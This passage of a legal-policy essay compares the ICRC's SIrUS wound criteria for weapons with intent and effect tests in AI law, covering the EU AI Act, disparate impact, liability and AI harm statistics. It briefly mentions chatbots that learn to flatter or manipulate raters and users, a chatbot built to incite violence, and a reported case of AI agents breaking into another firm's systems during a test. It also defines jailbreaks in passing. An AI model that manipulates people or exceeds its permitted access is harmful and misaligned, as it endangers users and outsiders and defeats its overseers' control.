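Some of the medical criticism at Jongny concerned the Red Cross wound classification and the data behind it. Critics also said the patients were unrepresentative, because most had been hurt by small arms in poor countries. Coupland answered that the data came from real conflicts.

The complaint about small arms is weak. The project calculated separate rates for bullets, fragments and mines, so a surplus of bullet wounds would not distort the rate for fragments. In any case, bullets caused only 31 per cent of the injuries in its main table of hospital deaths.

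Poverty is a more serious problem, because the quality of transport and treatment affects the death rates. Suppose a rifle hits 100 soldiers in a country with few ambulances. Of these, 24 die in the field and 76 reach hospital, where 3 more die. Field mortality is 24 per cent and hospital mortality is 3.9 per cent, so the rifle passes both parts of criterion 2. Now suppose the army gets helicopters. Four of the 24 who would have died in the field reach hospital alive, and surgeons save two of them. Field mortality falls to 20 per cent, but hospital mortality rises to 5 deaths among 80 patients, or 6.3 per cent. The rifle now fails, although total deaths have fallen from 27 to 25.

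Coupland's answer establishes that the rates describe something real, but they reflect the combined effects of a weapon and the medical care available. Data from a rich country's army would have had the same limitation. A government with helicopters to evacuate the wounded could reasonably doubt that a limit based on data from hospitals in Peshawar and Kabul was very relevant to its own rifles.

Critics also pointed out that a sniper's rifle would fail the mortality test, since snipers aim at the head or chest. The project replied that the criteria exclude the effects of aim because they depend on how a weapon is used. The principle is sound, but it cannot be applied to field mortality figures, which do not show how many of the shots a marksman aimed. According to Parks, military and police marksmen still rely for long-range shooting on the 7.62 mm cartridge of the M14, once the standard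 American infantry rifle. The same cartridge will therefore have a different death rate depending on who fires it.

A standard statistical way to reduce this problem is to compare people hit in the same part of the body. The figures below are invented to show how it works.

| Part of the body | Share of those hit who die | Share of hits, ordinary fire | Share of hits, sniper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 60% | 15% | 40% |
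| Trunk | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Limbs | 2% | 50% | 10% |

Multiplying each death rate by its share of hits and adding the results gives a mortality of 20.5 per cent for ordinary fire and 39.2 per cent for the sniper. The first figure is below the limit of 25 per cent and the second is far above it, although the bullet's death rate for each part of the body is the same in both cases. An analyst who applied one fixed mix of hits to both sets of data would get the same result for both. But this requires knowing where the dead were hit, and neither the ICRC's hospital records nor the army averages included that information.

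The objection applies only to criterion 2. A blinding laser meets criteria 1 and 4 however well the soldier aims it.

### Military necessity

According to McClelland, the legal criticism caused the greatest unease at Jongny. The medical criteria provided "only half the equation", he wrote, because an injury is superfluous only if it goes beyond what is militarily necessary, and nobody can determine that from medical facts alone.

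This is correct about the 1997 text. Any weapon that met one of the four criteria counted as causing superfluous injury, and military need mattered only in the exemption for anti-tank weapons. A defender could reply that the baseline already accounted for necessity, since armies had fought for generations with rifles and shells, and that a weapon with worse effects must therefore do more harm than war requires. But this assumes that a new weapon brings no new advantage, which is inconsistent with the project's own exemption for anti-tank weapons.

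The criticism is much weaker against the 1999 proposals, which asked states to weigh a weapon's effects against its military utility and to consider the alternatives. The experts at Jongny worked from the ICRC's January 2000 document, issued after that revision. Yet McClelland sets out only the four criteria of 1997 when he explains what worried them, so some of the unease may have been left over from the earlier text. The remaining objection was that the ICRC had not explained how to measure military utility.

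Governments had no measure either. Parks preferred a standard that Captain William Crozier, the American delegate, proposed at The Hague in 1899, which would have banned bullets that exceed "the limit necessary for putting a man immediately hors de combat" (out of action). Parks favored this over the ICRC's "effects-based" approach because it also takes account of a bullet's range, accuracy and reliability. But a reviewer cannot apply Crozier's limit without knowing what the bullet does to a body.

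Parks gave the example of the German army, which in 1905 replaced its round-nosed rifle bullet with a lighter, pointed one. The new bullet raised the range from 2,700 to 3,800 yards, but at short distances pointed bullets were more likely to turn sideways and break up in the body. Parks wrote that governments judged the gain in range and accuracy to outweigh a "marginal increase in injury". He gave exact figures for the gain in range but none for the increase in injury. A wound database could have supplied that figure, though governments would still have had to judge how much injury an extra thousand yards justified.

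Parks also objected to judging a bullet by a single wound. British 5.56 mm bullets have a thicker jacket than those of other NATO armies and seldom break up in the body, so they appear more humane. By his account, British soldiers have had to shoot an enemy ten or more times before he stopped being a threat. The British bullet would do better under the SIrUS wound grade, which describes one wound at a time. A mortality rate would avoid this problem because it counts people rather than wounds.

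At a Swiss workshop in March 2001, the English lawyer Christopher Greenwood, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, argued that suffering is not unnecessary if it is inflicted to protect civilians. Parks gives the example of expanding bullets, which make larger wounds but which some counter-terrorist units use because they are less likely to ricochet or to pass through the target and hit someone else.

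The SIrUS criteria covered the larger wound but not the bystander's safety, because the project left the protection of civilians to other rules. Yet the bystander's safety here depends on how the bullet is made, so it is a design-dependent effect by the project's own definition, and a fair comparison between two bullets would have to include it. Greenwood limited his argument to situations such as street fighting, where protecting civilians may require a more injurious weapon.

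### Weapons that governments had already banned

Another objection was that the experts knew which weapons governments had banned and had fitted the criteria to those bans. The Red Cross authors saw the match between the criteria and the bans as a discovery. Daoust and colleagues found it interesting that governments had banned, or tried to ban, weapons that injure by means other than the energy of a moving object. If the objection is right, the criteria openly state a judgement that people had already made case by case. That is a legitimate aim for a rule, but the match with the bans then doesn't prove that the rule is right.

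The criteria and the law seem to disagree about incendiary weapons. Burns were the only cause of injury that clearly exceeded the hospital limit of 5 per cent, and Daoust and colleagues group incendiary weapons with anti-personnel lasers, as weapons whose effects differ fundamentally from those of rifles and shells. But Parks lists flame-throwers and napalm among the means by which an army may lawfully kill enemy soldiers. If Parks is right about the law, this is partial evidence that the experts did more than copy existing bans.

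One of the main conclusions of the experts at Jongny was that reviews should be particularly rigorous for weapons that injure "by means other than explosives, projectile force or burns" and that have unfamiliar effects. This wording reclassified burns as a familiar kind of injury. There is a medical case for the change, since every surgeon knows what a burn is, but a familiar injury can still kill an unusual number of patients. The change also spared a class of weapons that armies already had from the more rigorous reviews.

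### Who should decide

Parks accused the ICRC of trying to "wrest responsibility" for judging weapons from governments. In his later talk, he argued that the Geneva Conventions give the ICRC tasks such as visiting prisoners and organizing relief, but no authority over weapons. He believed governments alone should decide which weapons are lawful, because they negotiate the treaties, equip the armies and fight the wars.

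The negotiation of Additional Protocol I gives this argument some support. McClelland notes that some delegates proposed an international committee to assess weapons. Article 36 instead left the task to each state, so agreeing to it did not commit a government to a test set by an outside body.

But the charge exaggerates what the ICRC proposed. Even under the 1997 text, governments would have applied the criteria themselves, in their own reviews, and the ICRC could only have recommended them. Its interest in weapons was not new either. It had organized two conferences on conventional weapons, in 1974 and 1976, that supplemented the negotiations on the protocol, and its expert meetings had helped prepare the ban on blinding lasers.

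The criteria threatened governments' freedom of judgement. It is hard to contradict a government that says a weapon's advantages outweigh the suffering it causes. But if the agreed limit for field mortality is 25 per cent and trials point to 35, anyone who sees the figures can challenge the decision. Many people would consider this the main attraction of a numerical standard. Governments had good reason to resist it while the numbers were as uncertain as those of 1997, but some would probably have resisted more reliable numbers too.

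### The Swiss ammunition test

Two disputes about ammunition in the same years help to separate the scientific difficulties from the political ones. The accounts below come largely from Parks, who took part in both disputes as an opponent of the proposed restrictions.

In 1995 Switzerland proposed new limits on rifle ammunition at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the blinding-laser protocol. According to Parks, by 2001 the proposal would have made a bullet's legality depend on how far it travels through soft tissue before it yaws, or turns sideways, and an international facility at Thun, Switzerland, would have carried out the tests. A bullet moving sideways pushes aside more tissue and is more likely to break up, so early yaw usually means a larger wound. A laboratory can measure the distance a bullet travels before yawing by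 firing it into soap or gelatine. Such a test could also have been used for SIrUS criterion 3.

The American objections were largely about measurement. The standard American and NATO 5.56 mm bullets begin to yaw after 11 or 12 cm on average. Parks estimated that 70 per cent yaw at about 12 cm, 15 per cent sooner and 15 per cent later, and he complained that the Swiss treated the early 15 per cent as the norm. Criterion 3 had a similar gap because it set no frequency for grade 3 wounds. A regulator may reasonably judge a bullet by its average shot or by its worst ones, but has to choose between them before setting a limit.

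The choice of test material also mattered. A bullet briefly stretches the tissue around it, opening a temporary cavity that then mostly closes. Soap keeps the shape of this cavity, while gelatine springs back and leaves something closer to the permanent wound. Parks argued that photographs of soap blocks therefore misled non-specialists, though he accepted that the stretching can do damage near less resilient organs when the shot comes from close range. He also pointed out that a bullet must travel some distance inside the body before it turns, so one that passes through an arm may leave before turning.

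Researchers could settle most of these points with an agreed test method and more data, but the likely results gave governments a reason not to try. The Swiss at first said their method would not ban any existing military bullet. But Parks reports that Swiss papers suggested the Russian AK-74 rifle's bullet would be illegal, and that Swiss representatives told the French that France's 5.56 mm bullet would certainly be banned. New protocols to the convention require consensus, so a single government could block the proposal. Switzerland withdrew it in 1995 and tried again without success in 2001. In 2002 the Swiss foreign ministry announced it would stop funding the effort.

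Parks believed the Swiss had acted for economic reasons. They had completed an expensive underground firing range at Thun in 1989, just as the Cold War was ending, and needed work for it. The timing fits his explanation but does not prove it. A government's motive for proposing a test also does not affect whether the test predicts wounds.

### The Raufoss round

The other dispute concerned a 12.7 mm bullet that the Norwegian company Raufoss designed to pierce armour and then produce blast and fire inside targets such as helicopters and light armoured vehicles. In 1998 the ICRC questioned its legality, describing it as an exploding anti-personnel bullet. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had banned explosive projectiles of this size.

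The round's purpose and effect were both in dispute. In its own material, the developer described the round as intended mainly for use against equipment, but also against people. The ICRC relied on tests of the round's effects. It invited experts from the four countries that manufactured the round (Norway, Belgium, Switzerland and the United States) to a meeting in Geneva. The experts challenged the tests, and their governments insisted on a new test. According to Parks, the new test refuted the ICRC's claim. The US Army's lawyers confirmed the round's legality in January 2000, and the ICRC dropped its objections the following year.

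The manufacturing governments did not object in principle to testing effects, since they demanded another test. They were arguing about whether a particular bullet explodes in a human body, which an experiment can help to answer, and the law already linked a consequence to the result. For SIrUS, governments would have had to accept both the measurements and a new rule about what followed from them. The manufacturing governments also had little to lose by trusting the test in this case, because the result allowed them to keep the ammunition. Governments do not hold a single view of such tests. Switzerland, for example, was pressing for stricter limits on rifle bullets while defending a larger bullet that it made itself.

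### What survived

The Jongny meeting, where experts called for rigorous and multidisciplinary reviews of weapons, eventually led to the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, published in 2006. At the next International Conference, in December 2003, states committed themselves to such reviews for all new weapons. The ICRC wrote the guide to help them, with comments from government experts in ten countries. Governments had accepted a procedure that brings scientific evidence to the reviewer but sets no fixed limit on deaths or wounds.

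Some states had such a procedure long before SIrUS. As Daoust and colleagues describe, Sweden set up a review body in 1974 whose members include doctors as well as lawyers, soldiers and weapons engineers. The body meets at least three or four times a year and decides by consensus. It cannot stop production of a weapon, but it can report its concerns to the government.

Daoust and colleagues also show that the medical criteria became factors to consider rather than fixed limits. They recommend that a reviewer ask how a weapon injures people, what mortality and which disabilities might result, and whether the military advantage outweighs the suffering. The reviewer still estimates mortality, but they set no percentage at which a weapon fails.

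It is hard to tell whether any government uses its own numerical limits, because there is no comprehensive record of how states carry out reviews. Medical limits would also often miss the main concern with AI-enabled weapons. Software that aims an existing gun changes who gets shot, but the wound is the same as before. For example, a reviewer of the armed vehicle Buchan imagined would measure how reliably it tells soldiers from civilians, and the resulting number would describe errors of identification rather than injuries.

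### Scientific and political causes

Weak data, especially for the mortality limits, is enough to explain why governments rejected the 1997 text. A careful reviewer with no political interest in the result could also have refused to use the text.

These weaknesses only partly explain why governments did not accept the criteria. The ICRC removed the numerical mortality limits in 1999 and told states to consider military utility, which met two of the main objections. Doubts about the wound classification remained, but they hardly justified rejecting the whole list of effects. By then governments were deciding whether to give outsiders a common standard for criticizing their weapons, and the United States opposed doing so in principle.

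Governments were more willing to give up a weapon when they knew which one it was. The blinding-laser protocol applied to a weapon that no army had yet used in battle. A general test applies to weapons already in service and weapons not yet invented, so a government that accepts it cannot know which weapons it will have to give up. The Swiss proposal raised the same fear, although it relied on a single measurement and used no hospital data.

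The SIrUS project had also lost much of its original purpose. It grew out of the dispute over anti-personnel mines, but governments adopted the Ottawa Convention, which banned those mines by name, on 18 September 1997, the same month the ICRC published the criteria. Opponents no longer needed to prove that mines caused superfluous injury, so the criteria had to win support for use against other weapons, which far fewer people were campaigning against.

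## Intent and effect in AI law

Governments refused to use a table of wounds to decide which weapons they could keep. Legislators have been more willing to judge AI by its effects, though not consistently. Some statutes require proof of intent, others prohibit certain results regardless of intent, and the European Union's AI Act does both.

### Manipulation in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its list of banned practices, Article 5 (*Prohibited AI Practices*), took effect the following February. The first item bans selling or using a system that deploys deceptive, subliminal or "purposefully manipulative" techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting how people behave. The ban applies only if the technique also impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision that causes, or is reasonably likely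 to cause, significant harm.

The words "or the effect" cover unintended results, as "or may be expected" does in the environmental rule of Additional Protocol I. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind the courts, confirm that "intent is not a necessary requirement". The Commission gives the example of a chatbot whose provider (the Act's word for a system's maker or seller) wants it to help people live healthily, but which urges some users to exercise hard without rest or water. If some of them can be expected to obey and suffer harm such as a heart attack, the ban applies even though the provider did not intend this, unless the provider took appropriate steps to prevent the harm.

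Although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent, the Commission applies it to the technique, which must be designed to undermine free choice or must "objectively aim" to do so. No human needs to have wanted the manipulation. A system may have learned it from training data full of manipulative writing, or from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model is trained on people's ratings and can get better ones by manipulating the raters. But manipulation that is "merely incidental" does not count if the provider took suitable precautions. It is hard to say whether a chatbot that learned to flatter because raters liked flattery manipulates purposefully or incidentally. The Commission offers little besides the provider's precautions to separate the two, so in practice manipulation may count as purposeful largely because the provider was careless.

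The "effect" in Article 5 need not have happened yet. An authority can use scientific knowledge and whatever is known about a system's use to show that the system is capable of distorting behaviour. This makes the ban mainly a test of foreseeable effect. The Act does not define significant harm. The European Commission suggests considering severity, scale, cumulative effects, the vulnerability of the people affected and whether the harm is reversible, and indicates that bruises would not normally qualify. It also asks whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and excludes harm from causes beyond the provider's control, such as depression brought on by events in the user's life.

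Intent still affects the penalty. Under Article 99, fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities setting a fine must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent. This resembles Paust's distinction between judging a weapon and judging the person responsible for it.

### Intended purpose and general-purpose models

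The Act's heaviest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring. Here the main test is the system's "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This is a test of the designer's intent, proved from documents. The Chinese laser of 1995 would have failed such a test because of its sales leaflet.

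The European Commission distinguishes an AI system's intended purpose from the "objective" in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. A company that designs a chatbot to exploit lonely customers is unlikely to disclose this in its promotional material, so an authority enforcing the ban on manipulation has to look beyond the documents that define the intended purpose.

CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* traces the concept of intended purpose to EU product safety law. The concept suits a product with one use, such as a kettle, far better than it suits a language model. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a general-purpose system determines its specific use and therefore defines its intended purpose. A user who chooses a high-risk use may then take over the provider's obligations. For example, a small employer who asks a general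 chatbot to rank job applicants could acquire the duties of a high-risk provider without being able to retrain the model or inspect how it works. The company that built the model can do both, but would have only the separate duties that the EU AI Act places on makers of general-purpose models.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose a partial remedy. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and its documents "do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help a provider whose examples or advertising promote it. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, accordingly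 warns companies against relying on blanket prohibited-use clauses.

Under this reading, a provider can "intend" a use that it merely failed to rule out. This is a sensible fix, but it stretches "intend" well beyond its ordinary meaning, and the result still depends on what the provider's documents say. A company could exclude recruitment from every document while employers went on using its model to rank applicants. Under an effects test, the result would depend on how often employers did this and what happened to the applicants.

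The law also rewards the exclusion by relieving the provider of a duty to help the customer. When a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, the provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should convert the system to a high-risk use. A customer who does so anyway must meet the duties for high-risk systems without that help.

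For physical dangers, the amended Act relies less on stated purpose. A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to reduce risks to health and safety, or if its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger people or property. A manufacturer cannot avoid this classification by calling the component a performance optimizer. None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

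### A ban with a test for each party

The same amendments added a ban that combines intent and effect more carefully. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

A provider breaks the ban if making such material is the system's intended purpose. It also does so if the system's design, training or capabilities make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer, meaning an organization or professional that uses the system, breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making such material.

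This closely matches the Red Cross distinction between design and use. The provider is responsible for effects that result from how the system is made, provided they are reproducible, while the deployer is responsible for its own purpose in using the system. The provider's safeguards must also "correct observed or reported misuse", so a company that meant no harm and released a reasonable product can still break the law by ignoring complaints.

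In April 2026, while the amendments were under negotiation, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argued in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when others misuse their systems or "jailbreak" them (trick them into ignoring their restrictions). The final text largely grants this protection, but it requires safeguards to take account of reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider could hardly claim that a jailbreak was unforeseeable if it had been circulating online for months.

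### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American courts have far more experience with an effects test, from employment discrimination cases. To prove disparate treatment, a claimant has to show that people were treated differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact requires no proof of motive, only that a rule neutral on its face falls more heavily on one group.

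The Supreme Court established the second kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Until 1965, Duke Power had openly confined Black workers at its plant in Draper, North Carolina, to the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job elsewhere in the plant. On the day the Civil Rights Act's employment rules took effect, the company began requiring new employees in the better departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high-school diploma. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in the state had completed high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. White employees hired before the requirements were still doing the same jobs well without a diploma.

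The lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate, and the Supreme Court did not dispute that. It held that Congress had directed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The company lost because it could not show that its diploma requirement or its tests were related to ability to do the work.

Congress wrote the resulting procedure into statute in 1991. The claimant first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying an equally useful practice that causes less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. The Red Cross recommended almost the same sequence to weapons reviewers in 1999, with military utility in place of business necessity. Governments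 found this approach too loose or too intrusive for weapons, but American courts have applied it to employers for decades.

Discrimination is harder to prove under the Constitution than under the employment statute. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave military veterans preference for many public jobs. Over 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men, so the legislature plainly knew the law would disadvantage women. The court held that discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. This definition contradicts the maxim that worried Carnahan in the blinding-laser debate, that people intend the natural consequences of their acts.

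The difference is especially important for machine learning because, as Herbosch points out in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, it relies on statistical correlations that the system finds for itself. A recruitment model trained on past hiring decisions may learn to mark down applicants with career gaps, and so reject more women. Because nobody chose that rule, a claimant who must prove a motive has none to point to.

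The US government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement since President Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025, which set out to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible and told agencies to give such cases low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money. The order's main argument is that employers who fear bad statistics will consider race to balance their numbers. That can happen, especially where an employer settles cases it could have won, although the business-necessity defence is meant to make it unnecessary. The president cannot repeal the 1991 statute, so workers can still sue under it, but they now have little federal help, and an individual applicant rarely has the data to show how a model treated everybody else.

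### Texas and Colorado

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". It adds that "a disparate impact is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate". The legislature wrote this intent requirement deliberately, whereas Niederlehner had to rely on a mistranslation to find one in the law of weapons.

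The phrase "by itself" means that a large disparity could still support a case that also had incriminating emails. But if Texas courts follow *Feeney*, a company that discovers the disparity and continues anyway has not necessarily formed the forbidden intent. The act does encourage companies to look for problems, by offering a defence to those that find a violation through their own testing, or through an internal review if they also follow a recognized risk-management framework. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

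Colorado's 2024 AI statute defined algorithmic discrimination by its effect, as any condition in which an AI system's use "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact". Developers of high-risk systems had to use reasonable care against "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of such discrimination. The developer's intent still mattered, because this duty covered only risks from the system's "intended and contracted uses".

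In August 2025 Colorado legislators postponed the start of the state's AI law from 1 February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for a rewrite. The 2024 wording is therefore more useful as an example of how to draft an effects test than as a guide to what Colorado now requires. In July 2025, as Herbosch recounts, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December the president created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He singled out Colorado's law in his order, arguing that it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results. This objection holds only if the unequal answer is the true one. Sometimes it is, but Duke Power's diploma rule also looked like a measure of ability until someone compared it with how well people did the job.

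### Negligence, defect and strict liability

Someone injured by an AI system usually seeks compensation under civil liability law, which allows it in several ways without proof that anyone intended the injury.

| Basis of the claim | What the victim must prove, besides harm and its cause | Role of the maker's state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional wrong | The maker wanted the harm or knew it was practically certain | Decisive |
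| Negligence | The maker did not take reasonable care against foreseeable harm | Replaced by what a reasonable maker would have foreseen |
| Defective product | The product was less safe than people are entitled to expect | Little, since even a careful maker can be liable |
| Strict liability in the full sense | Nothing more | None |

In a negligence case the court examines the maker's conduct. The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose the pharmacy with the dosing chatbot could have had a pharmacist check all its answers about children for £5,000 a year. If there was a 2 per cent chance each year of a poisoning that would cost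 £1 million, the expected loss was £20,000 and leaving out the check was negligent. If the chance was only 0.1 per cent, leaving it out was not negligent, because the expected loss was £1,000, less than the check would have cost.

This test is harder to apply to unpredictable systems, because *P* has to be an estimate that the maker could have made beforehand. A maker may argue that nobody could have foreseen the particular wrong answer, but courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Anyone can foresee that a chatbot answering medical questions will sometimes get them wrong. Experience also changes what is foreseeable, so a court might excuse the pharmacy for the first poisoning but probably not for the fifth.

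California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after the company's AI agents broke into another firm's systems during a test. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). On that argument, it does not matter that nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in. The dispute is over what the company should have expected and done beforehand, and its records of earlier tests may help to show this.

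In a product-liability case, the court looks at the product rather than the maker's conduct. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A product is defective if it does not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect". The court considers reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after release. The victim need not show that the maker was careless, so lawyers often call this regime strict. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume the defect, its link to the damage, or both.

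Foreseeability still matters in one of the directive's defences. In most cases the maker is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination, so a job applicant cannot use it to claim for a discriminatory rejection.

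Full strict liability is rarer. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, where whoever sets off the charge pays for the damage, however careful they were. Under this rule, the pharmacy would pay for every poisoning the chatbot caused, even if no reasonable check would have caught the error. As the purest effects test, strict liability gives makers a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to demand. But it also makes them pay for accidents they could not have prevented, so some would withdraw useful products.

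### The case for keeping intent

Businesses need to know in advance what the law forbids. A developer knows its own purposes before release but may not know all of its system's effects, and under Article 5 it also has to guess what an authority will later consider significant harm. This problem, which lawyers call fair warning, is a serious objection to fining or jailing people for results they could not have expected. It is a much weaker objection to an order to fix or withdraw a system, because the order tells the developer what is wrong before any punishment.

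Intent also affects how much blame people deserve. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". Criminal codes accordingly treat purpose as the most blameworthy state of mind, followed by knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A company that tested its system thoroughly and still hurt someone should probably pay for the damage, but few people would blame it as much as a company that set out to hurt someone.

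Deliberate abusers are also harder to deter, since they hide what they do. Suppose a fraud earns €1 million, causes €1 million in harm, and the perpetrators have a one in ten chance of being caught. A fine equal to the harm has an expected cost of only €100,000, so the fraud is still profitable. To change that, the fine would have to exceed €10 million. A penalty ten times the harm would be far too harsh for an honest mistake, so a court needs to know whether the harm was deliberate before imposing one.

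The argument that matters most to AI companies concerns tools that many people misuse. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios tried to hold Sony liable because customers used its video recorders to copy films. The Supreme Court refused by five votes to four because the machines were "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), it ruled against companies whose file-sharing software also had lawful uses, because there was evidence that they had distributed it "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". They had planned to court former users of Napster, a service notorious for piracy. A rule based only on the number of unlawful copies might have banned the video recorder. By considering intent, the Court could protect the recorder and still rule against companies that were building their business on infringement.

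This protection fits some AI systems better than others. Sony had no further contact with a recorder after selling it, and a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is in much the same position. But a company that runs a model on its own computers may be able to see misuse, block an account or change the model overnight, and the European Commission expects providers to act when they learn of prohibited use. Good intentions should excuse a maker less when it is better able to observe and correct the effects of its product.

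### Two systems under both tests

Two hypothetical systems show where each approach fails. The first is a recruitment tool, trained on a company's past hiring, that invites 30 per cent of male applicants to interview but only 15 per cent of equally qualified women. Nobody intended or noticed the disparity. The second is a chatbot that an extremist group has built to talk lonely young men into attacking strangers, which the police find before it has had any conversations.

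| Rule | Recruitment tool | Extremist chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act | No violation without other evidence of intent | Violation as soon as someone develops it |
| US employment law on disparate impact | Employer must justify the tool | Does not apply |
| EU ban on manipulation | Does not apply | Violation once it is on the market or in use, if serious harm is reasonably likely |
| EU product liability | No claim, because discrimination is not covered | No claim until someone is hurt |

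The recruitment tool is a strong case for judging AI systems by their effects. Women lose the same interviews they would have lost to deliberate discrimination, and if the law considers only intent, the employer has little legal reason to check for the disparity. None of the arguments for intent gives a good reason to leave the tool running. Concerns about fair warning and blame are reasons not to punish the employer for a disparity it did not know about, but they don't rule out an order to correct the tool, because such an order is not a punishment.

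Under a standard based only on observed effects, regulators could not act against the extremist chatbot until there had been an attack. A standard based on foreseeable effects would let them act earlier, because testers could have the chatbot talk to simulated users and see what it urges them to do. But if the chatbot were too clumsy to persuade anyone, its foreseeable effect would be close to nil, and a regulator who looked only at effects would have to clear it, although its makers would presumably improve it. The EU's ban would not cover it either, since the ban requires a reasonable likelihood of significant harm even when the objective is proven. Texas could still act, because its law depends on what the developers intended. Elsewhere, prosecutors would have to rely on ordinary criminal offences such as conspiracy or incitement.

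## The data needed to measure harm from AI

The workers who sued Duke Power could use census figures for the share of men with a high-school diploma. Nobody keeps comparable figures on how many people an AI system has harmed, or how many have used it without harm. A regulator applying an effects test has to combine evidence from news reports, legal notifications, company statements, surveys, and health and court records. All of these sources miss cases, and they tend to miss different ones.

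### What goes into a harm rate

Calculating a harm rate requires a case definition, a count of the cases that fit it, a measure of exposure and an estimate of how many cases go unreported. For the pharmacy's chatbot, a case might be a child who needs medical treatment after a parent follows the chatbot's advice on a dose. If the definition also included wrong doses that did no harm, the count would rise even though the chatbot had not changed.

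*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form of question to settle such choices in advance. The analyst specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm and over what period. For the pharmacy, the analyst might ask how many parents each year, among those who ask the chatbot about children's doses, have a child who needs treatment because they followed its answer. The analyst would then measure exposure by the number of parents who ask about doses, not the number who visit the website.

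Suppose an AI system has 100 reported cases of harm among 10 million users in one year, and 200 among 50 million users in the next. Reported cases have doubled, but the reported rate has fallen from 10 to 4 per million users. Whether the system has become safer depends on how many cases went unreported each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, same share reported | Year 2, smaller share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
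| Users | 10 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| Reported cases | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Reported rate per million | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Share of cases reported | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Actual cases | 200 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Actual rate per million | 20 | 8 | 40 |

In the last column, the actual rate has doubled since year 1, even though the reported figures are the same as in the column before. The actual rate is the reported rate divided by the share of cases reported. The reported rate fell to 40 per cent of its earlier level, so the actual rate has risen if the share reported fell further than that, which here means below 20 per cent. If the share stays constant, an analyst can judge the trend without knowing it, because it cancels out of the comparison.

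The share of harm that gets reported could plausibly change a lot over time. The first death that a family blames on a chatbot makes headlines around the world, but the fiftieth may get no coverage. Publicity can also increase reporting. After a well-known lawsuit, more families look through a relative's chat history and more journalists look for similar stories, so reported cases can rise even when harm has not.

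The change in the reported rate also depends on the unit of exposure. If the average user spent twice as long with the system in year 2 as in year 1, exposure would have grown tenfold in hours, compared with fivefold in users. The reported rate would then have fallen by 80 per cent per hour, compared with 60 per cent per user.

### Cases that never reach the recorder

Before a harm appears in a public database, somebody has to notice it, recognize that an AI system was involved, record it and pass the record on. The database's editors then have to find the report and decide that it fits their definition. Mengesha and colleagues describe these six steps as a funnel in which the losses compound. If half of all cases made it through each step, only 1 in 64 would reach the database.

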